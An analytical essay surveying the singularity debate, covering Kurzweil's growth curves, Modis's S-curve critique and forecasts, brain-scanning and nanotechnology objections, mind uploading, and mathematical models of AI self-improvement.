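Kurzweil's countdown stopped about 30 years before his book came out. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended the trend line to the month before he wrote, found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart, and asked what had happened to them.

*The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly in The Technium, explains the odd result. The horizontal axis measures time before the present, so the line ends at the present. Kelly argues that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was due in 1800.

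If each gap between events on a chart is half the time left before the chart's end date, an event eight years before that date is followed by others four years, two years, one year and six months before it, and so on. Infinitely many events fit in before the end date. This is hyperbolic growth, and whoever draws the chart chooses the date at which it becomes infinite.

Moving that date by two centuries would barely change the chart. An event 10,000 years before 2000 was 9,800 years before 1800, a difference too small to see on a scale of billions of years. Only the last few points would move noticeably, and someone like Franklin, drawing the chart in 1800, would have filled the recent end with inventions that seemed important then. The chart therefore can't date a singularity even to the right century.

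In his email to Drum and again in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006), Kurzweil agreed that one should not extend a log-log line into the future. He said the chart was only meant to show past acceleration, and that forecasters should plot growth against calendar time, then check that nothing will stop the trend. He also agreed with Kelly that the singularity is not a discrete event.

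This is a fair reply, but it means the countdown doesn't support 2045 or any other date. The chart also shows a different kind of growth from the one Kurzweil forecasts. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he considers equations in which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. He rejects them because matter and energy appear to be finite and because his computing data fit a double exponential. His case for a date therefore depends on the computing curve and what that much computing would make possible.

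### The knee of the curve

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that many technologies were approaching the "knee" of an exponential curve, the stage at which growth becomes explosive. Modis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that exponentials have no knee. An exponential grows at a constant percentage rate, so every part of the curve has the same shape. When Modis drew a single exponential at four vertical scales, the curve seemed to take off at time 70 on one scale and at time 7 on another.

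Kurzweil accepted the mathematics and answered with an example. When the network that became the internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, it grew from 10 million to 80 million, also in three years. The growth looks identical on a log scale, but it mattered to far more people the second time.

He is right that a technology's effect depends on its absolute level as well as its growth rate. But then the location of the knee depends on society, and nobody can find it by looking at the curve. Someone who thinks AI is about to become transformative needs evidence about what the next doublings would allow it to do.

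### Modis and the ceiling

Modis argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Growth that looks exponential is the early part of a logistic curve, or S-curve, whose speed depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much remains. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly while there are many rabbits and plenty of grass, but slow down as the grass runs out. The formula is

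X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time at which growth reaches half the ceiling, and a sets the steepness. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is tiny compared with the other term, and the formula reduces to the exponential M × e^(a(t − t₀)).

To see when the two curves diverge, let p be the share of the ceiling reached so far, so that the S-curve equals M × p. Rearranging the formula gives e^(a(t − t₀)) = p/(1 − p), so the matching exponential equals M × p/(1 − p). The exponential is therefore 1/(1 − p) times as high as the S-curve and exceeds it by a fraction p/(1 − p) of the S-curve's height.

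| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential exceeds S-curve by | Ceiling as a multiple of today's level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100 |
| 5% | 5.3% | 20 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 10 |
| 13% | 14.9% | 7.7 |
| 25% | 33.3% | 4 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |

(Modis describes the gap as a fraction of the ceiling, but the figures he prints are fractions of the S-curve's current height, as here.)

In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis reasons that most people would notice if a trend departed from an exponential curve by 15%. A trend that still looks exponential has therefore reached at most about 13% of its ceiling and has at least a sevenfold rise ahead of it. He also argues that a process that has achieved less than 10% of its potential can't yet have a serious effect on society, just as a seedling below a tenth of a tree's final height may still be eaten by rabbits. He concludes that any trend that looks exponential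 and seems about to explode will grow only by another factor of seven to ten. He could think of no trend that would be alarming after such an increase.

His historical cases allow slightly more room for growth. Around the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all the horses used for personal transport, total American oil production to date had reached about 7% of the ceiling he fitted, leaving room for growth by a factor of 14. In 2006 he had allowed a factor of up to 100. Even that would cap computing power at less than 10²⁵ operations per second, while Kurzweil was forecasting 10⁵⁰ and beyond.

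### Where the argument fails

The algebra is correct, but it only supports the lower limit. If a trend still looks exponential, a good deal of growth probably remains. The formula doesn't rule out a ceiling a thousand or a million times higher than today's level. To rule that out, Modis relies entirely on his claim that nothing below 10% of its potential can matter much.

Computer chips are a counterexample. Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors in 2000, when personal computers had already changed most offices. Apple's M3 Max had 92 billion in 2023. The Pentium 4 had less than 0.05% as many transistors as the M3 Max, and an even smaller share of the eventual ceiling, wherever that is.

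Better data would help only a little. Even with measurements accurate to within 5%, an S-curve is almost impossible to tell from a pure exponential, whether its ceiling is 20 times today's level or a million times. The same limit applies to newer trends, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

In Modis's own work on world population, the ceiling he got from fitting an S-curve depended mostly on which years he included. The data from 1900 to 2009 gave a ceiling of around 9 billion people, while the data since the time of Christ gave 1.75 trillion, nearly 200 times as many. He acknowledged that the second figure was very uncertain, with an error of up to 75% either way, but even the bottom of that range is almost 50 times his first ceiling.

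People have also tended to expect chips to reach their limits too soon. Modis reports that in 1995 Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, expected five more generations of chips, and that many years later he still expected three more.

### New curves for old

Kurzweil answers the S-curve objection by arguing that new methods replace exhausted ones. A rabbit population stops growing when it runs out of grass, but in his 2001 essay he called the resources for innovation "relatively unbounded" and expected the physical limits of matter and energy to constrain progress only after this century.

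Computer chips have since become another example of one method replacing another. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s because faster chips overheated. Manufacturers put more processors on each chip instead, and graphics chips that perform thousands of operations in parallel took over much of the heaviest computing work. Total computing power kept growing even after clock speeds, one of its main sources, levelled off.

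The first of Modis's two answers is that a chain of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Chemists, for example, discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and together the waves trace a single S-curve that ended when none were left to find. The example works because the number of stable elements is fixed. To apply it to computing, one would need to know how many good methods of computing remain, which is the same problem as finding the original ceiling.

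Modis's other answer is that growth slows between one curve and the next, giving society time to adapt. American oil fits this pattern well. Annual production peaked in 1970 and declined for decades, until shale drilling took it to a new record in 2018. But computing had no comparable pause when clock speeds stalled, because chipmakers were already developing other ways to improve performance. Neither Kurzweil's assumption that the next method will be ready in time nor Modis's assumption that it will be late is a general law, because history contains examples of both.

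Modis also questions the double exponential. In his 2006 review, he pointed out that Kurzweil gets it by dividing computer performance by price. If performance follows a rising S-curve and price follows a falling one, the ratio can grow very fast for a while and then slow down. The computing figures for 2025 are consistent with his doubts about the acceleration, though they show no sign of a ceiling.

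### Signs of a slowdown

Modis thought that some of Kurzweil's trends had already begun to bend. Kurzweil had drawn American economic output, adjusted for inflation, as an exponential and cited a correlation coefficient close to 1 as evidence. Modis replied that a high correlation is weak evidence, since two straight lines correlate perfectly even if one is nearly vertical and the other nearly flat. He instead used chi-square to compare how well an S-curve and an exponential fit the data. Chi-square adds up the squared distances between the data and the curve, weighted by the expected error, so a lower score means a better fit. The S-curve scored 1,112 and the exponential 3,250, and Modis concluded that growth would progressively slow from 2013.

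The threefold difference is less decisive than it sounds because the S-curve has an extra adjustable number, the ceiling, and turns into an exponential if the ceiling is high enough. Its best fit can therefore never be worse than the exponential's. Both scores also look poor. A curve that fits to within the expected errors should score roughly the number of data points, and Modis would have only about 80, since annual figures for the American economy begin in 1929. The result is good evidence against a perfectly steady exponential but weak evidence for any particular ceiling.

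In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner reported that the number of patents, relative to the number of people who could have produced them, had peaked roughly a century earlier and declined since. He took this as a sign that innovation was slowing. If inventing things has become harder, that is a problem for Kurzweil, who assumes that better tools make the next step easier.

Patents are a rough measure, because their value varies widely and the rules for granting them change. Huebner's ratio also measures invention per person, while the pace of technology depends on total invention. If each inventor produces half as much but there are four times as many inventors, the total still doubles. More people and more money could therefore offset diminishing returns as long as both keep growing, and machines that can do research might eventually offset them too.

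### How Modis's forecasts turned out

In 2012 Modis fitted an S-curve to the number of transistors per microprocessor, with a ceiling near 10 billion. The data did not determine when growth would end, so he required the curve to level off by the late 2020s, a date he considered conservative. Apple's M1 passed the ceiling in 2020 with 16 billion transistors, and three years later the M3 Max reached nine times the ceiling. If transistor counts had doubled every two years from the 3.1 billion of the Intel chip that Modis plotted for 2012, they would have reached about 140 billion by 2023. The M3 Max also contains graphics processors, so the comparison isn't exact, but its transistor count is much closer to the exponential trend than to the S-curve.

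His forecast for the internet was also wrong. He thought that use had peaked at 72% of Americans and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union. Elsewhere he expected it to climb from 18% to 33% within ten years, then pause until poorer countries had the infrastructure and education for another wave of growth. Growth did not pause, and the number of users worldwide roughly doubled in the decade after 2012. The UN's telecommunication agency estimated that 5.5 billion people were online in 2024, which implies that about two thirds of people outside the United States and the European Union were using the internet. The share within both is now above 90%.

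Modis also tried to judge how close Microsoft Windows was to exhaustion by looking at the time between versions. On his theory, these intervals lengthen until a technology is halfway to its ceiling, and then shorten. Windows XP had gone the longest without a successor, so he placed it at the midpoint and expected Windows to reach its end by the late 2020s. Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, nearly a year longer than XP.

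Modis's forecast for AIDS was more accurate. He fitted a curve to American data up to 1988 and predicted that the disease would level off at 2.3% of all deaths. By 1995 it had done roughly that, although many forecasters had feared far worse. Modis took this as evidence that society restrains dangerous trends without anyone planning it. He also cited American road deaths, which stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year from the mid-1920s until about 1980, even as the number of cars kept growing. The rate has since fallen to about half that, so the supposed balance was not permanent.

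In both cases people had years to respond to deaths they could count. They would not have that time with a machine that improved itself within days. Modis thought people would certainly refuse to give machines the power to overtake them, but Vinge expected competition to push people into granting it.

In his most ambitious forecast, Modis fitted an exponential and an S-curve to 28 data points, the amount of change that each past milestone had brought. The exponential put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinitely many more soon afterwards. The S-curve put the next one in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. If the S-curve is right, people born in the 1940s will have lived through more change than anyone before or after them. Modis also concluded that, if the curve is symmetrical, the universe will end about 15 billion years from now.

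In 2012 he saw no obvious candidate for a new milestone, and in 2021 he wrote that none had occurred in twenty years. If a milestone has to rank with nuclear energy or the discovery of DNA's structure, he was probably right that there had been fewer than five. This is strong evidence against the exponential version of the milestone curve, although Kurzweil had already said that nobody should extend it.

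It is less clear that there had been no milestones. In 2012, biochemists showed that they could program the CRISPR system to cut DNA at chosen sites, and a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a margin that helped start the present boom in AI. Modis had argued that people recognize a true milestone when it happens, as they did with the internet, but few outside the field saw the importance of that contest at the time. ChatGPT came out a year after his 2021 article. Hofstadter thought in 2006 that a singularity was possible only in the distant future, but he has since come to expect dramatic change much sooner.

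## Objections from brain science and nanotechnology

A computer needs a program before it can think, however cheap computing becomes. Kurzweil's curves covered only hardware. To get the software, he planned to scan the brain, the only working example of human intelligence, and copy its methods.

Scanners outside the skull cannot pick out single connections between neurons. A typical MRI image divides the brain into blocks a millimetre or more across, each containing tens of thousands of neurons. Kurzweil therefore wanted to scan the brain from inside, using robots the size of blood cells. They would travel through the capillaries, which pass within a few hundredths of a millimetre of nearly every neuron. The same kind of robot would later link the brain to the cloud. His proposed merger of humans and machines depends on nanotechnology as well as brain science, whereas machine intelligence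 might need neither.

### Vinge's conditions for failure

Vinge relied less on brain scanning, but in 1993 he conceded that a singularity might never come if any of three ideas was true. One was the minority view that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. The others were Penrose's and Searle's arguments against machine minds.

Penrose started from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He argued that a mathematician can see that such a statement is true, so human understanding can't consist of following such rules. He suspected that the brain exploits quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside its cells. The standard objection is that the mathematician knows only that if the rules are consistent, the statement is true, and a machine can prove that too. Kurzweil added in his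 2005 book that even if neurons did use quantum effects, engineers could build machines that did the same. AI programs running on ordinary chips have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. Penrose can still deny that these programs understand the proofs, but his argument no longer helps predict what machines will be unable to do.

Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. He follows the rules and gives sensible written answers to questions in Chinese without understanding them. Searle held that a computer is in the same position. The argument matters more to Vinge than to Good, because Vinge wanted machines that were "awake".

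A shortage of computing power would not by itself prevent a singularity. If computing power kept doubling every 15 to 20 months, as it had for the past 25 years, it would make up even the largest shortfall Vinge considered, a factor of ten billion, in 40 to 55 years. But each generation of chips is more complex than the last, so designers have to automate more of their work. If machines could not take over enough of it, Vinge reasoned, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s and a singularity might never happen. People would have superb signal processors and would probably think they were living in a golden age, but progress would end. In his *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005), Vinge imagined naive programmers sighing with relief that they finally had time to do things right.

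Processor clock speeds did stall at about that time, but the cause was heat. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer on Intel's board, told the science writer Adam Becker that the number of transistors in a chip package was still growing exponentially, although the cost per transistor had risen in recent generations. Becker reports this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever*.

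The minority view of neurons has held up better than the conclusion Vinge drew from it. In 2021, researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem found that they needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to reproduce the behaviour of a single cortical neuron. AI still improved because its builders didn't have to match the brain neuron for neuron.

### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist who worked for him, set out the best-known version of the software objection. They thought a singularity would be "a very long time coming". They pointed out that faster hardware only runs existing programs faster, and that smarter programs would require a scientific understanding of human cognition, which researchers had barely begun to develop.

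They expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Breakthroughs also come unpredictably and can force researchers to rethink what they had considered settled. Examples include the discoveries that connections between neurons grow stronger with use and that the cortex is organized in columns.

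AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* identifies two alternatives that Allen and Greaves also rejected. The first was to duplicate a brain without fully understanding it. Allen and Greaves thought a scan would not show how the parts behave, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate flight. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* discusses this analogy. The second was to build an intelligence from scratch, but AI seemed to them far from that and subject to the same brake. AI Impacts objected that Allen and Greaves never measured how fast either field was moving or how far it had to go. Without those figures, the claim that progress is slow and the goal distant does not rule out reaching it by 2045.

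In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, the biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb (2015) made a similar argument by comparing brain science with astronomy. Spacecraft had improved enormously, he observed, but astronomers had meanwhile discovered billions of galaxies, so the known universe had grown faster than anyone's ability to cross it. Similarly, he argued, engineers were about to fit as many transistors on a chip as there are neurons in a brain, just as neuroscientists were finding that a neuron does far more than a transistor. Yet Loeb also expected networks of crude, 1950s-style artificial neurons to make whole professions obsolete. He did not consider that these networks might eventually rival human intelligence without becoming more like the brain.

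In his reply, which *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes at length, Kurzweil compares his law of accelerating returns to the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the gas as a whole behaves predictably. He thought technology worked the same way, with unpredictable projects adding up to a smooth trend. The comparison is weak because a thimbleful of gas contains billions of billions of molecules that move almost independently, while a handful of companies develop the leading chips and depend on the same suppliers and customers.

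Kurzweil was more convincing when he said that Allen had misread his plan. He wanted to learn how types of neurons and larger modules work and then use the brain's methods in AI, not simulate a whole brain without understanding it. His main argument, however, was that the brain's design must be fairly simple because it has to fit in the genome.

### How much of a brain is in the genome?

In a passage reprinted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, Allen and Greaves wrote that evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors. Kurzweil answered that a separate design for every circuit would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome can hold.

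The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries two bits, which makes about 750 million bytes in total. Many sequences repeat, some hundreds of thousands of times, and Kurzweil subtracted the repetition. In *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Lanier on Edge, he put the remainder at 23 million bytes. He later estimated it at 30 to 100 million bytes in 2006 and 50 million in 2010. In 2010 he also assigned half of the total to the brain and equated that half with a million lines of code.

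Removing repetition doesn't shrink the genome to the size Kurzweil claimed, since the best compression programs reduce human DNA by only about a fifth. But biologists estimate that natural selection preserves roughly 8% of the genome, or about 60 million bytes, so his figure is reasonable, although for a different reason from the one he gave.

The wiring of an adult brain contains far more information than the genome. Recording which of 100 billion neurons each of 100 trillion connections leads to would take about 37 bits per connection, or some 460 trillion bytes in all. Kurzweil explained the difference by repetition and self-organization. By his count, the cerebellum repeats one module of four types of neurons about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complex module about a billion times. The genome starts a partly random process of growth, and learning then adds more information.

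Myers, the biologist who had mocked Kurzweil's countdown chart, replied that this argument confuses the genome with the brain that develops from it. In *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, a post reprinted by Gizmodo, he described the genome as a set of molecular tools that make cells respond to their surroundings. The brain forms through interactions among those cells, few of which anyone understands. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, added that counting the transistors in an Intel processor would not show that Microsoft Word is simple. He accepted that the cortex is repetitive, but said that each of its pyramidal neurons is unique and that the differences matter.

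Kurzweil and Myers disagreed less than they thought about what to do next. Kurzweil said he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome, and Myers agreed that it couldn't be done. As *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) points out, Kurzweil had also promised to explain only the brain's "basic functions", a phrase vague enough that he could claim success at almost any time.

A short formula can be very hard to discover. Kurzweil often compared the genome to the formula for the Mandelbrot set, which is only a few symbols long but produces an endlessly detailed picture. Someone who had only the picture would struggle to find the formula. The genome is even harder to interpret because it has an effect only inside a living cell, whose chemistry a simulation would have to reproduce. The genome's size therefore limits how much design information evolution could have stored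 there, but it is a poor guide to how long people will need to understand the brain.

### Intelligence without a map of the brain

Modern AI came from attempts to build intelligence from scratch, which Allen and Greaves had thought unlikely to succeed by 2045. Engineers train networks of simple artificial neurons on huge amounts of data, gradually adjusting the strengths of the connections. They didn't have to scan a brain or explain human cognition first, although some of their ideas came from biology. The artificial neuron dates from 1943, and image-recognition networks borrowed their layered structure from studies of the visual system around 1960.

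Language models also help to settle the argument about the genome. A few hundred lines of code can describe a language model's structure, while OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable numbers in 2020, all set by training. Kurzweil was right that a compact design can produce a very complex system, but most of the information comes from outside that design, as Myers argued. Kurzweil said in 2011 that learning adds information to AI systems as well as to brains, and that point has mattered more than his estimate of the genome.

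Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected that people can model systems they do not understand. He was right about this, but wrong to expect that brain scans would be the method. The complexity brake did not stop researchers from building neural networks, but it still applies to explanation, because they can't fully explain how the networks they train reach their answers.

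### Why a nanobot is not a small submarine

Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to develop alongside AI. In *The slow road to digital matter*, the physicist Richard Jones writes that in 2005 Kurzweil expected "full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025. Aeon's *Techno-pipe dreams* quotes a passage promising devices in the 2020s that could make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials, but no such device exists.

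Jones had explained the difficulty in *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004). Drexler imagined tiny versions of factory gears, bearings and robot arms, built from hard materials such as diamond. But physics works differently at that scale. The Reynolds number, which compares inertia with viscosity, is about a million for a human swimmer and less than a ten-thousandth for a bacterium, so a bacterium that stops swimming comes to rest within less than the width of an atom. Water molecules also constantly bombard small objects, which would make the parts of a tiny machine shake and bend. Surfaces attract each other strongly at short range, so a nanosubmarine would probably stick to the first one it touched.

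Kurzweil's robots would be thousands of times larger than a molecule, so molecular bombardment would jostle the whole machine less, but their working parts would still be small enough to be disrupted by it. Red blood cells have to bend to squeeze through the narrowest capillaries, and a rigid robot of the same size could get stuck.

Living cells are full of molecular machines that use these conditions. The machines have soft parts that assemble themselves as random motion brings them together, and they work by changing shape. Drexler took them as proof that nanomachines are possible and assumed that engineers could do better with stronger materials. Jones thinks evolution has already adapted life extremely well to this environment. If so, Joy had less reason to fear gray goo, because artificial replicators would struggle to outcompete bacteria.

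Jones did not say that Drexler's machines were impossible. His 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum said only that tiny repair robots would be "more bio than bot", as Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology* noted, although the magazine's contents page said that they "violate the laws of physics". Drexler's defenders reply that his designs have moved beyond the early sketches and that others have worked out medical nanorobots in detail. But that work is still theoretical, and Jones sees little progress on the practical problems he listed in 2005.

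Some supporters blame a hostile scientific establishment. Jones doubts this, because the quarrel was mostly American and researchers in China, for example, were free to ignore it. Meanwhile, the biological approach has produced molecular motors, DNA folded into chosen shapes, and the self-assembled particles of fat that carried the mRNA covid vaccines into cells.

Many in Silicon Valley expect superhuman AI to solve the remaining problems. Such an AI may well speed up the biological approach, since AI programs already design new proteins. But better proteins might cure diseases without recording a person's thoughts. If Drexler's approach is wrong for warm, wet surroundings, a superhuman AI may abandon it.

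### Copying a mind

The most ambitious proposed use of nanobots is uploading, or copying a person's mind into a computer. Becker begins his chapter with Kurzweil's plan to bring back his father, who died in 1970. An AI would combine 50 boxes of the father's letters, music and bills with DNA from his grave and memories that nanobots would collect from Kurzweil's own brain. Becker objects that nobody knows how to collect memories from a living brain, or how to turn this material into a perfect imitation of the dead man. Language models partly solve the second problem, because they can imitate a person's style from enough letters, but they can't recover what he never wrote down and nobody else remembers.

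Kurzweil says he could make a strong case that the copy of his father would be more like his father than his father would be if he had lived. He treats resemblance as what matters. Resemblance might be enough for a grieving son, but someone who uploads himself to escape death needs to survive, and a convincing copy could exist while the original was still alive. Searle's argument also applies, because a program might talk exactly like a person and experience nothing.

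If uploads could experience things, developing them might also cause suffering. Carrigan's *The millions of instances of (accidental) torture* reprints a passage from Becker's book about the trial and error involved. Small mismatches between what people see and hear make them feel sick. Early, faulty copies might suffer far worse, and developers might create thousands or millions of them before they got one right.

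Jones doubts that anyone could make an accurate copy of a brain in the foreseeable future. Engineers can simulate a processor without tracking its atoms because they designed its transistors to behave as on-off switches. Brains evolved without a similar need to separate computation from molecular detail, and Jones argues that the molecule is the brain's basic unit of computation. Learning also changes the brain physically, so an upload that could learn would need an accurate model of those changes as well as a snapshot of the brain.

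Kurzweil replies to this kind of objection in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, arguing that a brain region often processes information in a simpler way than its individual neurons do. Some evidence for this comes from insects. In 2024 researchers simulated a fruit fly's brain from its wiring, using the same simple rule for every neuron, and correctly predicted which neurons control feeding movements. Jones's molecular detail may therefore be unnecessary for simulating some reflexes, but nobody has shown that it is unnecessary for memories or a personality.

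### Brain maps and implants today

Scientists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, but they still can't simulate everything the worm does. A wiring map of the fruit fly followed in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In 2025 another team published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections, after recording the activity of many of the neurons while the mouse was alive.

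A map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, published in 2024, took up 1,400 terabytes, and a whole human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample. Researchers make these maps by cutting dead tissue into thousands of slices and photographing them with electron microscopes, so they are far from being able to scan a living brain from within. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. Cogburn's *The Simulation That Failed* compares that claim with a 2025 estimate by the neuroscientist Dobromir Rahnev, who thinks uploading is probably possible but might take 200 years.

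Brain implants have made more practical progress. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, put its first device into a person in January 2024 and had 21 people in its trials two years later. The implants let people with paralysis control computers by thinking about moving. Other groups have turned attempted speech into text at more than 60 words a minute, around half the speed of conversation. These systems decode the movements a person is trying to make, which is much easier than reading memories.

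Neuralink's first device had 1,024 electrodes, or about one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording calculated in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, going from a thousand neurons to all 86 billion would take more than 180 years. Kurzweil's cloud connection would not need every neuron, and a new method could break the trend. But he predicts the connection for the late 2030s, which leaves time for only one or two doublings at the old rate.

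Even a successful merger might preserve less of the person than its advocates promise. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil accepts Moravec's view that a hybrid brain would eventually be more than 99.999% nonbiological, with the biological part "pretty trivial". And if the merger comes decades after superhuman machines, people will first have to live alongside those machines as separate beings. Kurzweil answered the fear of losing control by saying that the machines would be part of us, but that would not yet be true during those decades.

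## Arguments and models of self-improvement

An intelligence explosion would need only machines that are good at designing machines, not brain scans or nanobots. I. J. Good did not say how large each generation's improvement would be, and philosophers, computer scientists and economists have since tried to work it out, first with arguments and later with equations and data from AI companies. They disagree mostly about how much a more capable machine speeds up research and how much harder each further improvement is to find.

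### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument. He used "AI" for a machine as intelligent as a person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
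2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his claim is much weaker than that of Vinge, who expected the human era to end within a month or two. Each premise also holds only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban.

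Chalmers expected human-level AI because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and engineers should be able to produce it too. The step from AI to AI+, or greater-than-human intelligence, depends on whether the method that produced the AI can be extended. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't extend the method to get cleverer children at will. With a learning program, developers can improve the algorithm or train it for longer.

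The step from AI+ to AI++ is an induction. As the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2012) summarizes it, for any degree of intelligence that exists, we can expect intelligence one degree higher. But the steps could get smaller and smaller, so that even endless improvement might never reach AI++. Chalmers therefore relied on the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can design a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can design one 10% more intelligent than itself. After 50 generations the machines would be 117 times as intelligent as people, and after 100 generations nearly 14,000 times.

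Chalmers thought denying this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. A journal later published 26 responses to his paper, and in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) he expressed "a mild disappointment" that none had focused on it.

He supported the thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet whose designs led to the computer. The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). According to an online summary of the paper, he objects that one case from the first years of computing can't show that returns stay high over many generations. Turing's colleagues may also have been just as intelligent but worse at designing computers.

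Other critics complained that Chalmers had not defined what he was measuring. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard him give the argument as a talk, wrote on the website of IEET, a think tank, that Chalmers consistently refused to say what AI, AI+ and AI++ meant. Chalmers partly answered this in the published paper, where he argued that he needed only some ability that helps its owner design systems with more of the same ability. If design skill itself is that ability, the objection about Turing's intelligence is much weaker, but Chalmers must then also assume that machines that get better at design get better at the other things people care about.

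### One equation, three kinds of growth

The simplest model of self-improvement is

dI/dt = c × I^k

where I is the machine's intelligence, t is time, c is a constant, and k measures how strongly the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached. Dividing both sides by I gives the percentage growth rate, c × I^(k−1). If k is below 1, this rate falls as the machine improves. If k equals 1, it stays constant and growth is exponential. If k is above 1, the rate keeps rising and intelligence becomes infinite at a finite time.

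If k = 2, c = 1 and intelligence starts at 1, the equation becomes dI/dt = I², whose solution is I = 1/(1 − t). Intelligence doubles by time 0.5, reaches 10 by time 0.9 and 100 by time 0.99, and has no finite value at time 1. The table compares this with two lower values of k.

| Time | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
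| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no finite value |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | – |

Even a value of k slightly above 1 makes intelligence infinite in finite time. With k = 1.1, this happens at time 10. No real machine could follow the curve that far, so the result means that growth would speed up until something outside the equation stopped it.

The proportionality thesis alone does not determine k, because it describes the gain from one generation to the next but not how long each generation takes. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last and takes a year, growth is exponential (k = 1). For k to exceed 1, the generations must become shorter or the percentage gains must become larger.

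If research effort grows as I^a, because better machines do more research, and the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence grows as I^b, then k = a − b. Growth can therefore accelerate even as improvements become harder to find, as long as research effort rises fast enough to keep k above 1.

The equation also needs a meaningful unit for I. If the k = 2 machine were rated on a different scale, equal to 1 − 1/I, its score would climb in a straight line from 0 to 1 without exploding. Nobody can say which scale is right without an independent measure of intelligence, so a claim about k means little without a statement of what I measures. Economists usually avoid the problem by counting something concrete, such as the amount of computing a task requires.

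### Gains that shrink

The computer scientist Toby Walsh predicted in 2016 that machines would surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that their intelligence would then run away. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, pointed out that a machine could improve itself forever and still hit a ceiling. Suppose it starts at 1 and gains 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. The total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, never exceeds 2. (The ceiling depends on the initial gain. A machine that began with a gain of one tenth, and halved it each time, would never exceed 1.2.)

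Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had raised many of the same objections but thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replied that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. This is correct, but the series grows extremely slowly. A machine improving this way would need 12,367 generations to get past 10 and about 272 million to get past 20. That would not be an explosion unless the generations also became very short.

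Walsh put more weight on the difference between being good at a task and being good at improving at it. He noted that deep learning had greatly improved speech and image recognition, but that only people had improved deep learning itself, and with difficulty. People also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to become better at learning in general. Yampolskiy replied that a machine superior to people in every field would also be superior at AI research, though he thought this objection was probably Walsh's strongest. AI systems have since begun to help improve AI, creating a real but small feedback loop. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had found algorithms that cut the training time of a language model by 1%.

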